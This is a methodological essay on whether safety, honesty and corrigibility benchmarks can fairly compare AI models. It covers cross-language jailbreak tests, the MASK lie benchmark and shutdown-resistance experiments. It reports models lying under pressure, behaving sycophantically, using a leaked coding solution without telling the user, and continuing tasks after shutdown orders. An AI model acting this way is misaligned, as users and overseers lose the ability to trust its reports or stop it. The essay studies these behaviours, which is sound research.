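Translating a test, like using lettered options or padding, can shift some models' scores more than others'. Translation may also change the request itself, which lettered options and padding do not. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model with a separate term for each possible cause of a change in score.

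The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests meant to draw out harmful answers. They used the requests in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language. GPT-5.2 rated the 1.9 million responses, and the researchers sorted the ratings into safe and unsafe.

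### One term for each cause

The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

This is the two-parameter logistic model with three extra terms. The groups are languages, and the same AI models appear in all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's robustness, or tendency to respond safely | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
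| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder this language makes every prompt | Language |
| τ | The extra hardness of this prompt in this language, which is DIF | Prompt and language |
| α | Discrimination | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose model J has θ = 2 and model K has θ = 1.5, and the prompts have α = 1 and β = 0. In Swahili, γ is 0.3, J's δ is −0.8 and K's is +0.2.

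| Chance of a safe response | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 88% | 82% |
| Prompt in Swahili, τ = 0 | 71% | 80% |
| Prompt in Swahili, τ = 1 | 48% | 60% |

J is safer than K in English but less safe in Swahili. Only δ can cause this reversal, because γ and τ make a prompt harder for both models alike. A prompt with a large τ distorts comparisons between languages, or between models tested on different prompts, but it does not change the order of two models that took the same test in Swahili.

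The equation has no term for a prompt that is harder in Swahili only for one developer's models, so it tests invariance between languages, not between model families. The equation also gives each prompt a single α for all ten languages, so it assumes metric invariance instead of testing it.

As with θ and difficulty in the simpler model, the responses alone can't determine all of these terms. The researchers use anchor prompts, whose τ they hold close to zero, to work out how much of a gap belongs to γ and how much to τ. But even with anchors, raising γ and every model's δ by 0.5 changes no prediction. The split between γ and δ therefore depends on what the researchers assumed about these terms in advance, although the difference between J's δ and K's δ doesn't.

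### Forty anchor prompts

To choose the anchors, Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts that got a safe response less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, since these carry little information. For each remaining prompt, they computed Lord's chi-square between English and each of the other nine languages, averaged the values, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. For the other 275 prompts, they assumed in advance that most gaps are near zero and a few may be large. The Asparouhov–Muthén method favors a similar pattern.

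This procedure is circular because Lord's chi-square compares parameters on a common scale, which the anchors are supposed to supply. Purification is the usual remedy, but here it left no anchors because it kept only prompts that worked alike in all ten languages. Without the 5–95% filter, it left some anchors, but they were so similar in difficulty that γ and τ became almost impossible to separate (their correlation was 0.94).

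As a check, the researchers ran logistic regression, which does not require a common scale. The anchors had a median chi-square of 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the other candidates. But the average anchor still showed non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages. The anchors behave more consistently across languages than other prompts do, but many are not invariant.

The researchers also simulated data with the same numbers of configurations, prompts and languages, and planted DIF in a known share of the prompts. They ran their selection method 300 times in each condition. The table shows the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had planted DIF.

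| Prompts with planted DIF | Equal numbers harder and easier in translation | Mix resembling the real estimates | All harder in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

Choosing prompts at random would give roughly the percentages in the first column. The method works very well when the biases balance, but does worse than chance when half of the prompts are harder in translation. In that case the planted gap was 0.46, so the anchors would be about 0.28 too hard on average. The estimate of γ would be too high by roughly that amount, and the other prompts' τ too low. This matters because the estimates of γ only reach about 0.7.

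The middle column is closest to the real data, but the researchers took its planted gaps from estimates that already depended on their 40 anchors. They call it a self-consistency check, not independent validation.

Flagging individual prompts was much less accurate. A prompt was flagged if its chi-square was significant and its difficulty differed by more than 0.5. This rule caught 32–40% of the prompts with DIF and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. At those rates, if a quarter of the prompts had DIF, nearly half of the flags would be false alarms. The rule should catch large gaps more often, since the typical planted gap was just below its threshold.

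The model also assumes a single trait. In a factor analysis of MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue, which reflects how much variation one factor captures, was 7.37 times the second. Zhang and colleagues required a ratio above 3, and they consider the ratio of 3.31 on XSafety, another multilingual test, borderline. Over-refusal showed up as a second trait for Desai and colleagues, but it can't on MultiJail because refusing always counts as safe there. Zhang and colleagues report one analysis for all the data, not one for each language, so configural invariance between languages remains untested.

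### The English reversal

Earlier studies found that safeguards weaken in low-resource languages, which have little training text. OpenAI's models often fit this pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five.

When each model is counted once, the reversal appeared in six of the 16 models. It was largest in xAI's Grok models that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. The rates for the reasoning versions were 10.0% and 6.8%.

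The result doesn't depend on the anchors, because it also appears in the raw failure rates. It barely depends on the reference language either. With each of the other nine languages as the reference, between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English.

A model might appear safe in Javanese because it did not understand the request. The researchers checked this for Grok in English and three low-resource languages, using another language model to classify the responses. About 2% of responses showed incomprehension, and with those excluded, Grok was still at least six percentage points less safe in English than in each of the other languages. The researchers also read 300 prompt-response pairs from configurations with this reversal, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the other language.

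On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English. Eight Grok configurations showed this reversal on MultiJail but not on XSafety, and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety. XSafety has different prompts and six different languages, and the researchers ran it only once. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, but whether a given model shows it can depend on the test.

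### Rankings from a single language

θ describes a model's robustness in the reference language, here English, because δ is zero in that language. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call θ language-agnostic. Rankings by θ under different reference languages had an average correlation of 0.88, which usually means that about 15% of pairs of models change order.

This probably also explains why 43% of the configurations ranked at least ten places higher or lower by θ than by failure rate across all ten languages. Within each language, the two methods ranked the models similarly, so the large differences are a reason to keep languages separate, but not evidence that simple failure rates misrank models tested in one language.

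In *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), two other models change order outside English. The benchmark uses harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scores each response from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.65 and GPT-4o averaged 0.56. Across all four languages they averaged 0.53 and 0.57, which implies about 0.49 and 0.57 in the other three. GPT-4o therefore scored 0.09 lower than Gemini in English but about 0.08 higher in the other languages.

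DeepSeek's two models scored slightly safer when the other languages were included, which fits the English reversal, but Grok 4.3's score did not change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. Those scores measure how well the filters worked in four languages, not how safe the models are.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that some languages are harder for every model, so a single correction per language is unlikely to be enough. It tested 24 models in eight languages with requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. Averaged over models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between languages. Individual models' refusal rates varied between languages much more than chance would explain, but the order of the languages differed from model to model, with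 average correlations between −0.01 and 0.13. In the equation, differences in δ mattered more than γ. These requests involve no illegal means, so a model that refuses more is not necessarily safer.

Political questionnaires show the same kind of interaction. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements, four times in each of three languages. The next table shows the economic scores, where lower numbers are further left.

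| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

On each of the test's two axes, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and either of the other languages. Some of those reversals mean little because the models had almost the same score. For instance, the three OpenAI models are within 0.07 of each other in English. But in French, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 are 6.6 apart, so someone who tested only in English would miss a large difference.

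The official translations are not the main cause of the shifts between languages. With new machine translations, 12 of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few statements kept their direction and remained robust. Rewording the statements mattered more. GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points to the right between English and Spanish with the official wording, but did not move with paraphrased statements. A different political test also produced shifts between languages, but partly in other models and other directions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not fit a latent trait model. They also cite work by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five Western European languages. The evidence supports checking each language, but not a general rule such as "French makes models more left-wing".

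### Where the prompt-specific gaps come from

The gaps that τ describes are not just noise. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data from their model. On that fifth, the model gave a safe response a higher predicted probability than an unsafe one 94% of the time with τ and 89% without it.

Poor translation explains few of these gaps. Automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so they explain about 1% of its variance. Native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali had almost no correlation with τ. But poor translation could still have large effects on a few prompts, even if the correlation across all prompts is weak. The native speakers rated only 40 translations as poor or unintelligible, and some of those had very large gaps.

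One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali version asks how to warm up a car. Models gave "safe" responses to the Bengali version only 43% of the time, presumably because there was no reason to refuse, and its τ was 8.2. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. Responses to these mistranslated prompts don't measure how models respond to the original requests.

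However, the hot-wiring prompt had a large τ in at least eight of the nine languages, and the Italian version is very unlikely to contain the Bengali mistake. Because τ is a difference from English, the large values may also come from models being unusually quick to refuse the English phrase. The choice of reference language matters a lot, since the lists of the 100 largest gaps under two different reference languages shared only about 55 entries on average.

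Even an excellent translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One of the 12 asked for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

Translation can also change an item's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination separately in each language and compared how the items ranked. On average, difficulties correlated at about 0.5 between two languages, but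 discriminations correlated at only about 0.1. When the researchers randomly split the models in half within one language, the two halves' discriminations on the mathematics test correlated at 0.61, so estimation noise is not the main reason for the low correlation between languages.

If safety prompts behave similarly, metric invariance fails, and it is wrong to give each prompt a single α. Some of what Zhang and colleagues count as τ could then be a difference in discrimination. The non-uniform DIF in their anchors also supports this, although results from small models on mathematics and knowledge questions may not apply to refusals.

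The ranking of models can stay much the same even when some items change in difficulty between languages. In the mathematics test, the researchers chose half of the items using difficulty estimates from one language, then used those items to rank models in another. This ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from the full test. For general knowledge, the correlation was 0.88, but it fell to 0.73 when the researchers also chose items by their discrimination and the chance of guessing correctly. Items were generally stable across languages, with Swahili the main exception. It showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) in 69% of the knowledge items, compared with 21–27% in the other five languages.

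### Measurement error or different behaviour?

As with prompt formats, the answer depends partly on what the score is for. If a model refuses a request in English but complies with a correct Swahili translation, a company with Swahili-speaking customers should count that as a real failure.

Under Meredith's definition, a shift between languages is bias if the model has a single level of safety across languages, but it can be impact if the model has a separate level in each. We cannot tell from the responses which is right, because they do not let us separate γ from the average δ. Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoid the choice by treating a political score as the result of a particular model, language, questionnaire and wording, without assuming an underlying ideology that is independent of language.

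*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes that tested two open models in ten languages. The institutes looked for mistranslations and scoring mistakes, and had people check the judge's verdicts. When the verdict on an English response differed from the verdict on its counterpart in another language, the responses themselves differed in content in over 80% of cases. English responses were usually slightly safer than those in other languages, but they were less safe on privacy.

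The judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Its most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. A model that writes more such responses in Japanese than in English would wrongly look safer in Japanese.

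Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with two human raters almost perfectly in English (an average kappa of 0.96) but less well in Chinese and Bengali (0.73). These figures are rough because they rest on only 30 responses per language. If the judge were too lenient in Bengali with every model, English could look worse than it is, but that could not explain why Grok's models do worst in English while OpenAI's often do worst in Swahili or Javanese. To produce that pattern, the judge's errors would have to depend on both the language and the model family. The pattern, together with the 300 pairs that the researchers read themselves, makes real differences in behaviour the more likely explanation for most of the reversal in Grok.

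In a stronger test, people would score all the responses after translation into one language, without knowing the original language or the model. The test would also need requests that native speakers wrote themselves, matched in meaning and severity across languages. Zhang and colleagues know of no multilingual safety benchmark that fully meets this standard.

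## Can one model be shown to be more honest than another?

A tester can usually see from a response whether a model refused a request. A lie is harder to identify because the tester must also establish what the model believes. An honesty test may measure some models' beliefs better than others'.

### What TruthfulQA scores mix

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of truthfulness, scores what a model asserts and does not measure what it believes. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also rated how informative the answers were. The best version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful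 and informative on only 21%.

A model that says smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may believe the superstition, may be repeating a phrase common in its training data, or may know better and say it anyway. Only the last is dishonest, but all three answers receive the same score. Lin and colleagues present TruthfulQA as a measure of truthfulness, and note that it would be hard to establish whether a model "knows" an answer.

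TruthfulQA scores also depend on capability, in a direction that has changed over time. In 2021 the largest models generally did worst, apparently because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. When the researchers changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA scores now rise with scale. Petrova and Burden cite TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability. If a new model beats an older one on TruthfulQA, greater knowledge is therefore a likely reason.

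Scores also depend on the answer format. In TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, the score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true reference answers, so a model can't pass by declining to answer. The choice of questions may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on its largest version and dropped those it consistently got right, which produced 437 of the final 817 questions. An equally truthful model with different weaknesses would find those 437 easier.

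### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept as true. The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

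1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, in which telling the truth conflicts with some other aim. The model might have to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a falsehood.
2. Without the pressure, the tester asks the model about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two related questions follow. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
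3. A language model acting as judge works out which answer to the proposition each response implies, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

A response is a lie if it differs from the model's belief and honest if it matches. A third category combines evasive responses with cases where the belief is missing. The published honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so it counts everything in the third category as honest.

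Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated labels agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had responded and with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Excluding evasive responses, its answers matched the automated labels 83.6% of the time. Both checks suggest that MASK usually detects real contradictions, but neither shows that it does so equally well for every developer's models.

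The next table gives the results for six models. The last column is the number of lies divided by the total number of lies and honest responses.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Lies among clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
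| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of all the models tested, about half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But nearly three-quarters of its responses were evasive or came without a stable belief. In the rest, it contradicted its own belief about half the time, as one would expect on yes-or-no propositions if its statements were unrelated to its beliefs.

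The choice of score also matters for larger models. Llama 3.1 405B's lie rate was 5.4 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a difference of about three standard errors. The two were practically tied among clear responses, and also when Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a scenario as a lie if the model lied at least once (44.9% and 44.7%).

### Equal honesty, different lie rates

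Suppose an honesty test has 500 scenarios about well-known facts and 500 about obscure ones. Models A and B are equally honest, in that when either has a belief about a fact, it lies 20% of the time if the fact is well known and 40% of the time if it is obscure. Both have beliefs about all the well-known facts, but A has beliefs about 400 of the obscure ones, while B has beliefs about none of them.

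| Scenarios included | A's lie rate | B's lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Those where the model itself has a belief | 29% | 20% |
| Those where both models have a belief | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, which uses MASK's scoring method, B appears much more honest because it knows less. Dropping the scenarios in which a model has no belief reduces the gap but does not close it, because A's remaining scenarios are harder than B's. Only the last row compares the two models on the same scenarios. In Meredith's terms, the test is not invariant, because two equally honest models have different chances of passing the obscure items.

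Something similar probably happens in MASK, since larger models gave consistent answers to the belief questions more often. The correlation between training compute and the honesty score was −0.60. It weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded scenarios in which a model had no consistent belief, and disappeared when they also used the ten-run score. In the discussion of their online announcement, *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they kept these scenarios in the main score because they were unsure it would be fair to drop different ones for different models. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it declines.

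Using only shared scenarios makes a comparison of two models fairer, but it narrows the test. Including a very small model would limit the test to facts that model knows. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on the private scenarios, reports that evasive responses and missing beliefs together account for roughly 25–35% of each model's results. That range is wide enough to change the order of models whose honesty scores are a few points apart.

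In 27% of the private scenarios, the system prompt supplies the relevant fact, so the tester does not need to ask what the model believes. These scenarios could serve as anchor items, at least for models that read the prompt correctly, but they are open to another objection.

### Lying or playing a part?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use one of these scenarios to illustrate a common ambiguity. A model that deceives after a system prompt gives it a role may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be playing a character as instructed. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious fiction, but models can still interpret the same prompt differently.

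The effect on scores could be large. Suppose models A and B each lie in 20% of the scenarios they take seriously and always play the deceptive role in those they read as fiction. If A reads 20% of the scenarios as fiction and B reads 5% as fiction, their measured lie rates will be 36% and 24%.

Prompts can also change what a model believes, and Smith and colleagues describe cases where this seems to have happened. A model that contradicts its earlier answer may therefore be sincere both times. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that present new evidence, but a more credulous model could still change its mind more often and so look less honest.

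Results from 2026 show how much the treatment of role-play matters. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test on the 1,000 public questions, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a modified version. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* use "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role.

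| Model | Version of MASK | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Modified | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | Rectified | 1.90% |

The fall from 27% to 0.67% could be due to a more honest model, the new rule or both. Running Grok 4.20 under the new rule would help separate the two effects. Excusing role-play is reasonable, but the rule may favour models that announce it, because a model that writes "in character, I would say" is easier to excuse than one that plays a role without saying so.

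The rule also matters for release decisions. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, xAI had capped this lie rate at 50%, then released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9%. The company argued that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. The cap would be far easier to meet under the rectified rule.

Anthropic's models have scored well on the ordinary test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 reports, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 then reported a decline, with the model more often writing false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system prompt asked for them. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false but considered them "low-harm". It is unclear whether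 the rectified rule would excuse such responses, so we cannot rank Claude against Grok using the two companies' figures.

Honesty measures also differ in what they count as an assertion. In some MASK scenarios, the user supplies a draft containing a falsehood and asks the model to continue it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automated lie detector on responses from a small Google model. In 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms on these scenarios, the model had continued a false draft and the reference judge had scored the response as "no commitment". A model that tends to continue such drafts will look much less honest under the detector's standard than under the judge's.

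The way the scenarios were collected could also introduce bias. According to Scale Labs, the prompts were written against seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A prompt that one model failed may fit that model's weaknesses better than those of an equally honest rival. This bias cannot explain the whole ranking, because Grok 2 had the highest lie rate and no xAI model was among the seven.

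The MASK honesty score is fairly reliable for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 55.1% in the original study, 51.9% on Scale Labs' private set, and 53.6% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). However, a bias specific to the model would be present in all three scores. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) changed the test itself by using a different judge and comparing statements with either the model's belief or the truth, so its scores also depend on what the model knows.

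### Sycophancy tests have the same problem

A model that starts with more correct answers has more of them to abandon when a user disagrees. Suppose model A initially answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 50%, and each gives up a fifth of its correct answers after the user disagrees. A's accuracy falls by 18 points and B's by 10. A test that reports the drop in accuracy, as the one in the Grok 4.5 card does, would make B look less sycophantic. Dividing each drop by the model's initial accuracy gives 20% for both, but these rates may still not be comparable, because B's correct answers could be mostly about easy facts, which are easier to defend.

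Sycophancy tests also measure different things. The Grok 4.20 card reports two such tests. In one, a user adds a wrong suggestion to a factual question, and the score is how often the model's answer changes. In the other, two users with opposite beliefs ask the same question, and the score is how often the responses differ substantially.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, one agent | Grok 4.20, several agents |
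|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes after a wrong suggestion | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Responses differ between users with opposite beliefs | 36% | 35% | 38% |

The version with several agents is the least sycophantic on the first test and the most sycophantic on the second, but the differences are small and may be due to chance. Anthropic's audit defines sycophancy more broadly, to include unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could do well on both of xAI's tests and still praise users' poems excessively.

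Sycophancy is not always dishonest either. Petrova and Burden include it in their honesty category, but if the user has convinced the model, its changed answer states what it now believes. To check whether the model was convinced, a tester could ask for its own view later in the same conversation, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Asking in a new conversation would not work, because the model would no longer have the user's argument. A dishonest model might also lie in its answer to the tester.

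### Do internal probes avoid the problem?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe for deception learns to distinguish activations recorded during lies from those recorded during honest statements. It could in principle detect a lie without the belief questions and without the model admitting to it.

Different models have different activations, so each needs its own probe. Researchers can give the probes a common reference point by setting each to flag 1% of honest responses, but the probes may still catch different shares of lies. If model A's probe catches a larger share than model B's, B will look more honest even when both models lie equally often. Similarly, a judge that misses more of one model's refusals makes that model look less safe.

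Researchers could correct for the difference if they knew how many lies each probe catches, but measuring this requires examples from each model that are definitely lies. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create false beliefs to achieve something. If the labels come from MASK, the uncertainty about role-play in MASK also affects the probe. A probe may also miss kinds of lie it was not trained on, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

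Intervening on a model's internal activations provides better evidence that they affect its behavior. *Activation Steering* altered the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in a direction associated with honesty, and the model's MASK score rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. This shows that the direction influences Llama's score, but it does not provide a unit for comparing Llama's honesty with Claude's.

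Internal methods may be most useful for behaviour that MASK leaves out. Anthropic examined transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that describes the model's activations in words. In some of them, the model appeared to consider a caveat important but did not include it in its response. Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the findings do not show how often the model does this, let alone whether it does so more often than another company's model.

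### What would justify the claim for two named models?

Some gaps between models' lie rates are too large for missing beliefs to explain. In the original MASK results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of scenarios and was evasive or had no belief in another 25.8%. Even if we count all of those as lies, its rate is 52.4%, still below Grok 2's 63.0%. But 52.4% is above GPT-4o's lie rate of 44.5%, so the same calculation does not settle that comparison.

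Role-play could still explain the gap between Claude and Grok. It could account for all 36 points if the share of scenarios treated as fiction was at least 36 percentage points higher for Grok 2 than for Claude. That would be a large difference, but xAI's figures fell sharply when the rule changed, so role-play is hard to rule out without a test.

A tester could present each scenario in two versions, one openly fictional and one in which a real reader will rely on the text. The scenarios should concern facts that both models state consistently. If Grok still lied more often in the second version, the difference would be less likely to come from how the models treat open fiction. The tester could also ask each model afterwards how it had understood the request. People who do not know which model wrote a response should check the judge's verdicts separately for each model, and the tester should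 report results by scenario type. The claim needs to state the settings, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% on Scale Labs' leaderboard when it reasoned before answering and 72.3% when it did not. The result could also change if a model recognizes that it is being tested.

Such a study could show that one model contradicts its beliefs less often than another under this kind of pressure. Calling it more honest in general would also require evidence from other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as a secret impostor, and found a correlation of −0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.45. Winning also takes skill, so even a precise result would be hard to interpret. Records of whether models mislead people in ordinary work would be more relevant.

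Anthropic's comparison of its own models shows why a single test is not enough. On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than Claude Opus 5. In the company's automated audit, which simulates a wide range of conversations, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. In a small set of coding tasks where the solution had been left in the files, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, less often than Opus 5. The coding result is more relevant to someone choosing between the two for coding, while MASK is more relevant to someone worried about operators who request disinformation.

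## Can one model be shown to be more corrigible than another?

A tester doesn't need to know what a model believes to see whether it stopped, so corrigibility looks easier to test than honesty. To interpret a failure to stop, though, the tester has to know why the model carried on, since a disposition to resist shutdown is only one possible reason.

Some tests ask models for an opinion. For example, the 103 corrigibility scenarios used by Petrova and Burden include asking a model whether it would want its kill switch removed. Current models score similarly on these scenarios. Corrigibility was the easiest of the six categories, with an average score of 4.24 out of 5, and the best and worst models differed by only 0.80 points, compared with 2.46 for avoiding manipulation. The category also combines behaviours that may not belong together. Across the 24 models, scores for accepting corrections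 had a correlation of −0.21 with scores for self-preservation. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.21, so the data give no reason to average the two scores.

Other tests give a model a task, order it to stop partway through, and record what it does next.

### The wording of the order

The best-known test of this kind comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. Its researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to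 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over the current task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were at most 7 points apart under the original wording and 72 points apart under the next. They would appear equally corrigible on a leaderboard based on the original wording.

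In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
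| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% includes only runs in which Gemini complied immediately. The team counted every other run as a failure, even if Gemini did not resist, and it often tried to submit its answers early or save them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive.

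Palisade's clarified instructions, placed sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, had not completely removed resistance. When the DeepMind team tried these instructions in its own environment, they again worked less well than DeepMind's. Both groups had tried to write a clear order, but their instructions had different effects.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that a clear order may only outweigh a model's reasoning that staying on would help it finish its task. The model would still reason this way, and that could affect what it does in cases that no instruction covers. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports a claim this broad, since Palisade studied one task with no serious harm at stake, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

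Whether one model can be shown to be more corrigible than another depends largely on the exact claim. If operators rarely state that shutdown takes priority over the task, a model that stops only when told this is less corrigible in ordinary use than one that stops either way, whatever its motive.

### Disposition, conflicting instructions or ability?

Suppose model A stops when ordered to in 95% of scenarios and model B in 80%. B may be less disposed to accept shutdown, or it may interpret the conflict between the order and the task differently. Or the models may differ in ability. B may misunderstand how to stop, or A may stop only because it cannot work out how to continue. Distinguishing between any two of these explanations requires a separate control.

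| Rival explanations | Control condition | If the gap remains | If the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition or conflicting instructions | State that the order outranks the task | Disposition | Conflicting instructions |
| Disposition or ability | Ask for the same actions for a reason unrelated to shutdown | Ability | Disposition |
| Conflicting instructions or ability | Keep the conflict, but let the model stop or continue by naming a listed action | Conflicting instructions | Ability |

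The DeepMind team used the first control, but its clarified message also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently because it believed this was how to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% could therefore come from a clearer priority, a clearer procedure or both. As the commenter points out, the first control also cannot rule out a weak disposition to resist that a firm order overrides. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task helps here, because a model that valued its own continuation should still resist.

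Differences in ability could also have contributed to Palisade's results, since Thorstad describes the three models with the highest rates as the most capable of the 13. A weaker model might comply only because it is unable to resist.

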